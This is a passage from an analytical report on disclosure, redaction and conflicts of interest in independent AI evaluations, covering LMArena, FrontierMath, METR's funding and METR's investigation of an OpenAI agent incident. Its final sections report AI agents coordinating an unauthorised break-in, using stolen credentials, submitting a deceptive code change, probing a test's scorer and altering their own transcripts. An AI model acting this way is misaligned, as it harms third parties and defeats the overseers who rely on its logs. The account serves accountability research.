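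Meta had earlier entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that was customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to add the version that anyone could download. The original score may well have been accurate for the customised version, but most people would use a different one.

The operator then changed several rules. It had first planned to mark scores as provisional only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, and only until 2,000 new votes came in. The policy that LMArena (2025) issued in September instead marks the score of every model with earlier anonymous tests as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. It also provides for a public list of retired models and a log of changes to the method. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live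 and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adds that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and that Arena will publish the score. Developers who want a listing shortly before release must confirm in writing that they will release the model that Arena tested.

Developers can still test many unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any model they like, which was the central complaint. Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, but wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither, and the only limit in its policy is the capacity of its own system. Arena's own rules let developers withhold results, so they don't need a contract that gives them a veto over publication.

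### What evaluators may rightly withhold

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some material private, the clearest being that publishing it could help people cause harm. ISED gives the example of test sets with questions and detailed answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It also warns that a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would give the public a step-by-step guide to doing the same.

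Holdout items also have to remain secret. ISED thinks evaluators may need to withhold a large part of a test set, because a developer could use the published items to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how much they need to withhold.

Personal data is another reason to withhold material. People who chat with a model may mention their health, their employer or their neighbours, and a transcript can identify them even without a name. Arena uses software to remove personal and sensitive data before it shares conversations. An evaluator who interviews a developer's staff has a similar duty to protect their privacy, especially if they have criticised their employer.

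Trade secrecy is the easiest ground for developers to abuse when they want to withhold information. A model's size, its training methods and the design of its filters can all be real secrets, because a rival could copy them. But a rival can't build anything with the sentence "The model completed three attacks", so the developer's only reason to hide it would be the damage to its reputation. For each proposed cut, evaluators could ask whether a competitor could use the information to build something.

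These grounds for withholding nearly always apply to details and rarely to a result. An evaluator can publish the success rate of an attack without the attack, or a score on a private test without the questions. One exception is a filter that ignores requests in a particular language, because reporting that result tells readers how to get past the filter. In such a case, the evaluator should wait for the developer to fix the filter before publishing, but not indefinitely.

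### Different versions for different readers

Layered disclosure, the alternative to a single censored report, gives the public, trusted bodies and the developer different amounts of detail. For a hazardous test set, ISED suggests the public should learn how the evaluator created and checked the questions, perhaps with some harmless made-up examples. A trusted body might receive the real questions after careful vetting, if it had a legitimate need for them.

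The table applies this idea to each kind of material. It combines ISED's advice with SecureBio's rules on private tests and fills the remaining gaps with one plausible arrangement.

| Material | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way past the safeguards | The general type of attack and how often it worked | The full method | The full method, so that it can fix the weakness |
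| Hazardous questions | How the evaluator made and checked them, with harmless examples | The questions, if it needs them | Overall scores, without the answers |
| Holdout items | How many there are, and whether scores on them differ from the rest | The items, if it needs to check them | Overall scores only |
| Personal data | None | Only what it needs to check a finding | Only what it needs to fix a problem |
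| Trade secrets | The general subject of the cut and its effect on the conclusions | The full passage, in confidence | It already has them |

The developer should see more than the public about an attack on its model, but hardly any more about a holdout set, because it is the party most able to train on the test items. An evaluator therefore has to decide who sees what separately for each kind of material, and can't simply show more of everything to the readers it trusts more.

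Public readers also need to know what is missing. SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and an evaluator could add who asked for each cut and why. In the invented example, the evaluator might write: "At the developer's request, we removed the results for one version of the model as confidential. The remaining results do not show that the model is unable to carry out these attacks." This would prevent the most serious misunderstanding without revealing anything about the three attacks.

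In such a statement, the evaluator is judging its own cuts, and a developer with a right of approval could demand changes to the statement as well. Someone else must therefore be able to compare the public version with the full one. The antidepressant studies were possible only because the FDA held the original plans and results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* notes that without the FDA's records, nobody could have concluded that the ten altered trials were negative. A trusted body could do the same for AI evaluations, but only if it is free to tell the public when a summary or a redacted report is misleading.

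### Do the remedies work?

The first remedy is to register each evaluation before it begins. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general protocol for this in *PREP-Eval*. They note that commercial developers have a strong incentive to report only the benchmarks on which their systems do well, and that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about whether there were unreported tests.

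Carro and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0* divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date. The evaluator can still change the plan later but must document and explain every departure in the final report. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the protocol could form part of the contract for an evaluation, which would commit both sides to it before either knew the result.

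In the example of 100 models, readers with access to a register would see 100 plans and 88 reports. They couldn't know what the 12 missing reports contained, but they could work out that between 4% and 16% of the evaluations had found a flaw. Without the register, they would see only the 4.5% rate among published reports. Registration also makes some kinds of editing easier to catch. If the plan listed the version without safeguards as the main subject of the test, a report that covered only refusals would look odd to anyone who compared the two.

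Publishing the plan for a pre-release test could reveal that a developer is about to launch a new model. The evaluator could instead submit a sealed plan that becomes public after a fixed period. Unsealing the plan at launch would be simpler, but if the model never launched, the plan would never become public. *PREP-Eval* offers little evidence on this problem. Its six worked examples include a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems, but no confidential test of an unreleased model.

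Medicine has more experience with registration. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials without a positive result, seven (47%) had an article that agreed with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs by Turner and colleagues' later count. Articles exaggerated the newer drugs' average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

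That is a large improvement, though the evidence covers only a few drugs. The authors think the new rules played a major part, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement anyway. Even so, more than half of the unfavourable trials still had no honest article. Six had no article at all, and two appeared only in a combined analysis that emphasised a positive result. Enforcement was weak, with over $5 billion in possible fines uncollected, and a voluntary register for AI evaluations would have even less power to enforce its rules.

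The same authors recommend going further and using Registered Reports. Journals that use this system review a study's question and methods and provisionally decide whether to publish it before the research begins, so the result can't influence that decision. Developers and evaluators could do the same without a journal. If a developer gave permission to publish in the contract and kept only the right to request cuts on listed grounds, it couldn't withdraw that permission after seeing a bad score.

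Another remedy is for the evaluator to publish its own report, as SecureBio does. This also lets an evaluator publish corrections, as Apollo Research did for its own claim in the GPT-5 system card. But separate publication mainly limits the developer's control over how findings are summarised. It doesn't remove a developer's veto over publication or help readers who read only the system card.

The last remedy is a log in which the evaluator lists all its completed assessments, including those it didn't publish. A log takes less work than registration and would expose suppression directly, but it is less reliable because the evaluator writes it afterwards and could leave something out. If the agreement itself is confidential, as OpenAI's is, the evaluator also might not be allowed to name the developer that refused permission.

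A report may be missing for reasons other than a cover-up, such as the developer abandoning the model or the test breaking down. If every early trial counted against developers, they might commission fewer of them and learn less about their own models. A log could avoid most of these problems by listing tests of early versions separately from assessments of release-ready models, and by giving totals instead of names. An evaluator might write, "We completed 14 assessments of release candidates this year and published 11. In two cases the developer refused permission, and one model never launched." This wouldn't identify any developer unless the evaluator had so few clients that readers could guess.

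## Which conflicts of interest matter, and does disclosing them help?

An evaluator with an unrestricted right to publish may still soften a report, without being asked, because it wants something from the developer. Evaluators make many judgement calls, such as which tests to run and whether to write "we found no evidence of danger" or "we could not rule out danger". A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias these choices, whether or not it does, so disclosing one is not an admission of bias.

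### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

The most familiar conflict is that an evaluator paid by a developer may want the next contract. An evaluator with ten similar clients can afford to lose one, but an evaluator that earns 60% of its income from a single developer might have to dismiss staff if that developer left. This pressure probably affects the choice of tests most, because readers never see a harder test that the evaluator decided not to propose.

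The direction of the bias depends on what is being tested. Developers usually want high scores in mathematics and low scores for help with biological weapons. An evaluator who wants to please the developer might spend weeks on elicitation for a mathematics test and stop early on a biology test.

Developers also give evaluators free credits to use their models. Credits spent only on the agreed tests leave the evaluator with nothing afterwards, but credits for its own research are much like a donation. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits as only partly so because the provider can withdraw them. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests without controlling the computing, funding or model access never had more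 than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a supplier's approval.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can be a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. An evaluator that also sells advice to a developer could lose both contracts over one unfavorable report. Accenture, for example, does business with Anthropic beyond its evaluation work.

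Staff who own shares in a developer have a direct financial stake in how it is evaluated. A researcher with $300,000 of the developer's shares loses $6,000 if an unfavorable report lowers their value by 2%, and a report that delays a major launch could cost the researcher far more. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so an evaluator that hires them may take on the conflict without wanting it.

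A past job at an AI developer can bias a researcher for or against the company, since the researcher may trust former colleagues too readily or may have left angry. Evaluators hire former employees because they know where to look for problems. A possible future job at a developer is harder to defend, since it brings the evaluator no extra knowledge and gives the researcher a reason to stay on good terms with the company. It would probably affect tone first, for example by changing "serious" to "notable" in a draft.

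Some interests favour alarming results. A donor who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may be more impressed by an evaluator that keeps finding dangers. An evaluator that has campaigned for or against strict laws may interpret an ambiguous result as proof that it was right. A company that sells monitoring software gains when its tests show that models need monitoring, and a company with its own model gains when a competitor's model does badly. Readers who look only for payments from the developer will miss these interests.

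Finally, evaluators who test models before release need the developer to invite them back, even if they take no money from it. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access, even if nobody censors them.

The most worrying conflicts of interest involve benefits that a developer can grant or withhold after reading the report, such as another contract, another invitation or a job. A researcher who left a developer three years ago and sold their shares has much less to lose from an honest report, though the earlier job may still affect whom they believe. Large donors can also punish an evaluator, but they rarely have a stake in the score of a particular model.

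### FrontierMath

The best-known undisclosed conflict of interest in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or type them into common online tools. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

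On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that it scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI hadn't mentioned OpenAI in the first four versions of its paper on the benchmark. In the fifth, released the day o3 was announced, it thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark".

A month later, an Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that many contributors had not known about the connection. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a set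 of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

| Date | What contributors knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | Some knew that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Many didn't know even that. | Nothing |
| November 2024, benchmark announced | No change | The problems were unpublished, so that companies couldn't train on them |
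| 20 December 2024, o3 announced | Epoch AI sent them no separate notice | OpenAI had given unspecified "support" |
| January 2025, after the complaint | The funding, ownership and access | The same |

Epoch AI said its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. This explains the public silence until December, but not why so many contributors knew nothing about the sponsor, since the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them it was an AI company. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them systematically. Besiroglu also wrote that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". The contract also does not explain why the December acknowledgement left out OpenAI's ownership of the problems and its access to the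 solutions, which mattered more to anyone interpreting the score.

It is unclear whether the access inflated o3's score. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several commenters replied that a company could keep that promise and still benefit by running many experimental versions of a model on the problems and developing the one that did best. That version would have been chosen partly because it got lucky on those particular questions, as the best of fifteen prompts would be.

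A holdout set could settle the matter, but Epoch AI's staff described theirs inconsistently. Besiroglu wrote about a set "unseen-by-OpenAI" as though it already existed. At about the same time, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the organisation was still developing the set and hadn't yet verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it. The official account then said that OpenAI would see the 50 problems but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions stops a company from training on them, but its own mathematicians could still solve the problems.

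Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, possibly with more computing power, and Epoch AI used a somewhat different set of problems, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December lacked the information to treat the 25% as they should have, as a company's own measurement on problems that it owned. OpenAI's rivals also had no comparable chance to practise.

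OpenAI has since commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish this information. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists donations by date and amount, ranging from $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025 to $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026. Such a list would have revealed OpenAI's payment, but readers of a FrontierMath score also need to know who has seen the questions. This information should appear next to the score, because few people who read about a benchmark will look up the finances of the organisation behind it.

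### How evaluators are funded in 2026

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing developers' money. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its income comes from donations, apart from a small share earned by giving technical help to the European AI Office. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute.

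In October 2024 The Audacious Project, which pools donations from several philanthropists, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND (RAND, 2024). On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay the promised money over several years, but it is still a lot for an organisation of METR's size, and lets METR turn down a developer's fee without risking its survival.

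METR has also tightened its rules on individual donors. In a fundraising post collected in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. The current rule, in METR's *Why donate?*, bars donations made by these employees or at their direction. The change makes sense because much of their wealth may be in their employer's shares, so the earlier rule could in principle have let METR take nearly half of its income from people whose wealth depended on the companies it assessed.

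Developers also give METR large amounts of free model use, and METR applies it to its own research and engineering as well as to evaluations. METR and the developers recruit from the same small group of people. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the staff. It also notes that several major donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticized METR.

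An evaluator's donors can have a financial stake in a developer even if the developer gives the evaluator nothing. One of METR's funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn is also well known for his worries about AI, so it isn't obvious whether he would prefer a reassuring report on Anthropic or an alarming one. Either way, saying only that METR takes no money from AI companies would leave out his investment. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it couldn't remove, and a donor's large shareholding in the company under assessment would be worth including.

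Few evaluators could copy METR's approach. SecureBio, for instance, asks developers to pay for some assessments. Philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will pay evaluators now that developers have promised to use more of them. Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they depend on politicians, who may want to attract those developers to their country.

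### Evidence from drug trials, pollution audits and jars of coins

No study has measured the effect of money on AI evaluators' findings. Medicine has the most evidence on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

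The reviewers also found that sponsored studies were no different from other studies on most standard measures of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. A sponsor can also get a favourable study without breaking any rule of method, for instance by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's. Likewise, an AI evaluator could disclose every setting of a test that was unlikely to find problems.

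As with drug trials, a good methods section in an AI evaluation doesn't make the funding irrelevant, but the ratios from the review don't carry over to AI. The studies in the review weren't experiments, and companies may choose to sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. Drug companies also often design the trials they pay for, whereas many AI evaluators choose their own methods. And a drug company nearly always wants its product to do well, while the result an AI developer wants depends on what the test measures.

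*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with auditors whose position was closer to that of an AI evaluator. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Under this system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

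Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about it.

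The rules in Gujarat required plants to pay their auditors, so everyone there knew who paid. The main conflict of interest in the old system was therefore fully disclosed, but most violations still went unreported. This is strong evidence that naming the payer can be nearly useless when the payer also chooses the auditor.

AI evaluation differs in two important ways, though. Pollution auditors in Gujarat competed for cheap, routine work, while the few AI evaluators depend largely on their reputation with researchers who read their reports closely. A second auditor can also check a pollution reading at the same chimney, but a second AI evaluator can get the same unreleased model only from its developer. The experiment changed assignment, payment, checking and incentives together, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve on its own. METR, for example, already works without fees,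 so a central pool would change little for it unless a third body also decided which models it assessed.

The third study suggests that disclosure can even do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could study the jars up close, advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Half of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned about this incentive.

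| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4.00. The guessers became more suspicious but subtracted only another $2.67 from the advice, so their guesses rose by $1.33. They were also less accurate and earned less than guessers who weren't told about the incentive. The paper suggests that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people they had warned.

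Like the guessers, readers of an AI evaluation who learn that the developer paid for it still don't know how much to discount a reassuring conclusion. But the students were advising strangers who couldn't check the advice, and they had no reputation at risk. If an evaluator exaggerated as much as they did, other researchers would probably notice eventually, at least if they could test the same model. The students also couldn't refuse the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) describes later experiments in which advisers could, and those who had to disclose their conflicts were more likely to avoid them. METR and other evaluators can also avoid conflicts, by refusing a fee, asking a shareholder to step aside or walking away from a contract.

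Disclosure therefore probably helps most before an evaluation starts, because an evaluator that must publish its interests may give some of them up. It also helps specialists who know which parts of a report to check. It helps much less for an ordinary reader who has only one report and cannot test the model.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Several authors want to remove conflicts instead of just disclosing them. Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and their co-authors give the most detailed plan in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026. They cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if one withheld the top rating. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

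Under their plan, the law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund, in advance and on a sliding scale. The fund's administrator would publish each job, and qualified evaluators would apply with a test plan and a price. A committee would first check whether each applicant was competent and free of serious conflicts, then compare costs. If several qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company being evaluated could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

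The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages, such as delivery of the evidence, without seeing the findings. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The Gujarat experiment similarly combined assignment and a central pool with repeated measurements.

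The system would also include two bans. Staff couldn't assess a company if they or their immediate family directly held its shares, a rule taken from AEF-1. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess, just as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary version in July 2025. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to $10–50 million for each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. A voluntary fund could start sooner because no legislature has to act, but its contributors could stop paying after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board,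 which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta gave the board's trust $130 million at the start, and the trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't dismiss them directly. But the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time.

Each remedy leaves something for evaluators to disclose:

| Interest | Structural remedy | What readers would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
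| Fees | Pooled fund that selects and pays the evaluator | Who pays into the fund and who governs it |
| Free model use | The fund buys computing and credits | Any free use the evaluator still receives |
| Other business | Ban on selling advice or repairs | Contracts from before the ban |
| Equity | Sale of the shares, or exclusion from the work | Who stepped aside, and when |
| Past and future jobs | A waiting period in both directions | Recent jobs and any job talks |
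| Donors | Many donors, with a limit on each one's share | The largest donors and their stakes in AI companies |
| Competing products | Exclusion from tests of direct rivals | Products whose sales the result could affect |
| Policy commitments | A second evaluator with different views | Public positions on the question under test |
| Need for renewed access | Assignment by a third body, with a guaranteed right of access | What the developer refused to provide |

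The main practical obstacle is that the field is small. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a committee that rotates the work among them has little choice, and a developer can guess who will come next. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer might remove the people who understand its models best. Under rotation, a new evaluator would also spend some of its few days learning what the last one already knew. Evaluators could start by rotating the person who leads the work and signs the report, which would weaken personal ties while keeping the organisation's experience.

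A fund's administrator might also come to prefer established methods, or favour evaluators that never cause trouble. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with fixed terms for committee members, yearly financial audits and a public body that approves the budget. Kalkar and colleagues also have interests in the outcome, since they work for organisations involved in AI evaluation and their plan includes grants for newcomers and for shared methods. They disclose that two of them organise one of the projects they recommend. These interests are a reason to let people outside the field design the grant rules, though they don't make the plan worse.

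Policy commitments and political views are the hardest conflicts of interest to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure these conflicts or how far they affect evaluators. Excluding everyone with an opinion on AI would leave no experts. A second evaluator with different views could at least show which conclusions depend on the evaluator's views.

A pooled fund would remove the payments that worry most critics, but a developer would keep much of its influence if it could still choose how many days of access to grant. Guaranteed access may therefore matter more than independent payment for an evaluator such as METR, and less for a small company that depends on fees.

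### A model conflict statement

Until such a system exists, readers depend on what evaluators disclose. Many reports could manage with less than this invented statement, but it covers every interest in the table:

- **"The developer paid us $180,000 for this assessment, which is 9% of our income this year. The payment did not depend on the results."** The share of income shows how much it would hurt to lose the client, which the amount alone doesn't. An evaluator that can't reveal the exact sum could give a range.
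- **"It also gave us credits worth about $400,000. We used $300,000 of them for this assessment and the rest for our own research."** Readers can now distinguish the cost of the test from a gift. In this case the gift is more than half the size of the fee, so a statement that mentioned only the fee would have been misleading.
- **"We sell the developer no other services and are not negotiating to do so."** The second half covers an evaluator that hopes to win a consulting contract after it delivers the report.
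- **"One of our researchers holds shares in the developer and took no part in this work. Nobody who wrote or approved the report holds shares or options in the developer or a direct competitor, and neither do their immediate families."** The statement includes the people who approved the report because a director with shares could soften a draft without having run a single test. Shares in a competitor matter because they would reward a harsh report.
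- **"Two of the six authors used to work for the developer, one of them until March 2025. A third began talks about a job there during the assessment and left the project the same day."** A question about current employment alone would miss all three. Readers may also want to know which parts of the work the third author had finished before leaving.
- **"Our largest donor provides 30% of our income and has invested in one of the developer's competitors."** A list of donors is less useful without their investments, which most readers have no time to look up.
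- **"We have publicly supported a law that would require assessments like this one. We sell no products that these results could promote."** The first sentence reveals an interest in finding problems, which readers might otherwise overlook in an organisation that takes little money from developers.
- **"The developer does not own our test questions and has not seen the answers. It saw 40 of the 200 questions in an earlier assessment."** This would have prevented most of the confusion over FrontierMath. The evaluator should also report whether the model did better on the 40 questions.
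- **"The developer chose us for this work and will decide whether to invite us again. We have assessed its last four models."** Most evaluators can't avoid this conflict, and for that reason often don't think of it as one. The number of earlier assessments shows how long the relationship has lasted.
- **"These statements cover the four years before publication. A member of our board who did not work on the assessment checked them against our records."** Without a stated period, "we have no other business with the developer" could be true only since last week. The check by a board member is weak evidence, since the board belongs to the evaluator, but it makes a named group responsible if the statement turns out to be false.

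## What did the outside investigations and embedded evaluators of 2026 disclose?

In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI's AI agents, which had broken into another company's systems. METR told readers most of what they needed to know about the terms of its work, including facts that weaken its own conclusions. In September Anthropic appointed Accenture to supply its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the appointment before the work began and left some of the most important terms open.

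### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were meant to be taking a hacking test in isolation from one another, but they coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Their main aim was to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an unusually full account of the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took part under a contract with METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they asked how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two days in early August. It invited them for another two days in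 mid-August, when it gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

The extra days improved the report. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to the others. The investigators might have published the mistake if they had had only the original two days.

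The investigators had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long, and three people working twelve hours a day for six days would have had about ten minutes for each. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

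One example comes from a footnote quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report. An agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The model that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second model, asked to check the first, suggested that the summary might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents had approved it. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of analysis, and copies of the same model had taken part in the incident.

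The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because the agents under investigation had altered some of them. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and all the cases they saw were small.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI set the period under investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The Indian Express reports that the whole episode lasted about two months. The investigators' seven agreed questions didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's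 planned fixes or how it handled its investigation.

They also couldn't run the model most responsible for the attack, an internal research prototype. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, such as changing the model's instructions slightly to see whether it still joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had said a month earlier that an investigation should above all establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The August report describes the reasons agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack, but it can't show how the agents came to have those reasons.

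These limits affect how readers should interpret OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day. METR and Redwood Research hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. Readers could easily think the two groups had confirmed it, because OpenAI wrote that it had worked with them on a third-party assessment that informed its analysis. OpenAI's report is also the only one of the two that covers the whole episode, so for most of those two months the public has only the developer's version.

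### Who controlled METR's report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and noted where OpenAI had cut numbers or part of an agent's name.

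According to a one-sentence statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the report notes a cut. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important cut, the statement would have had to disclose that one existed. METR still judges what counts as important, but the statement is much more informative than "the developer reviewed this report".

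OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can't see which passages changed, so a list of the main edits would have helped.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for this investigation, worth about $400,000 by its estimate.

The most revealing disclosure about interests is in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access rarely say this in print, and the admission confirms that such pressure can influence a report even when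 the evaluator takes no money.

The investigators revealed a good deal that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private and explained the conditions under which they worked, so it seems too harsh to say, as one LessWrong commenter did, that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter is right, though, that OpenAI chose the scope, could cut the text and can decide whom to invite after the next incident. The report is good evidence about what the agents did in the second week of July, but much weaker evidence about how safely OpenAI runs its agents in general.

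### A pilot that disclosed less

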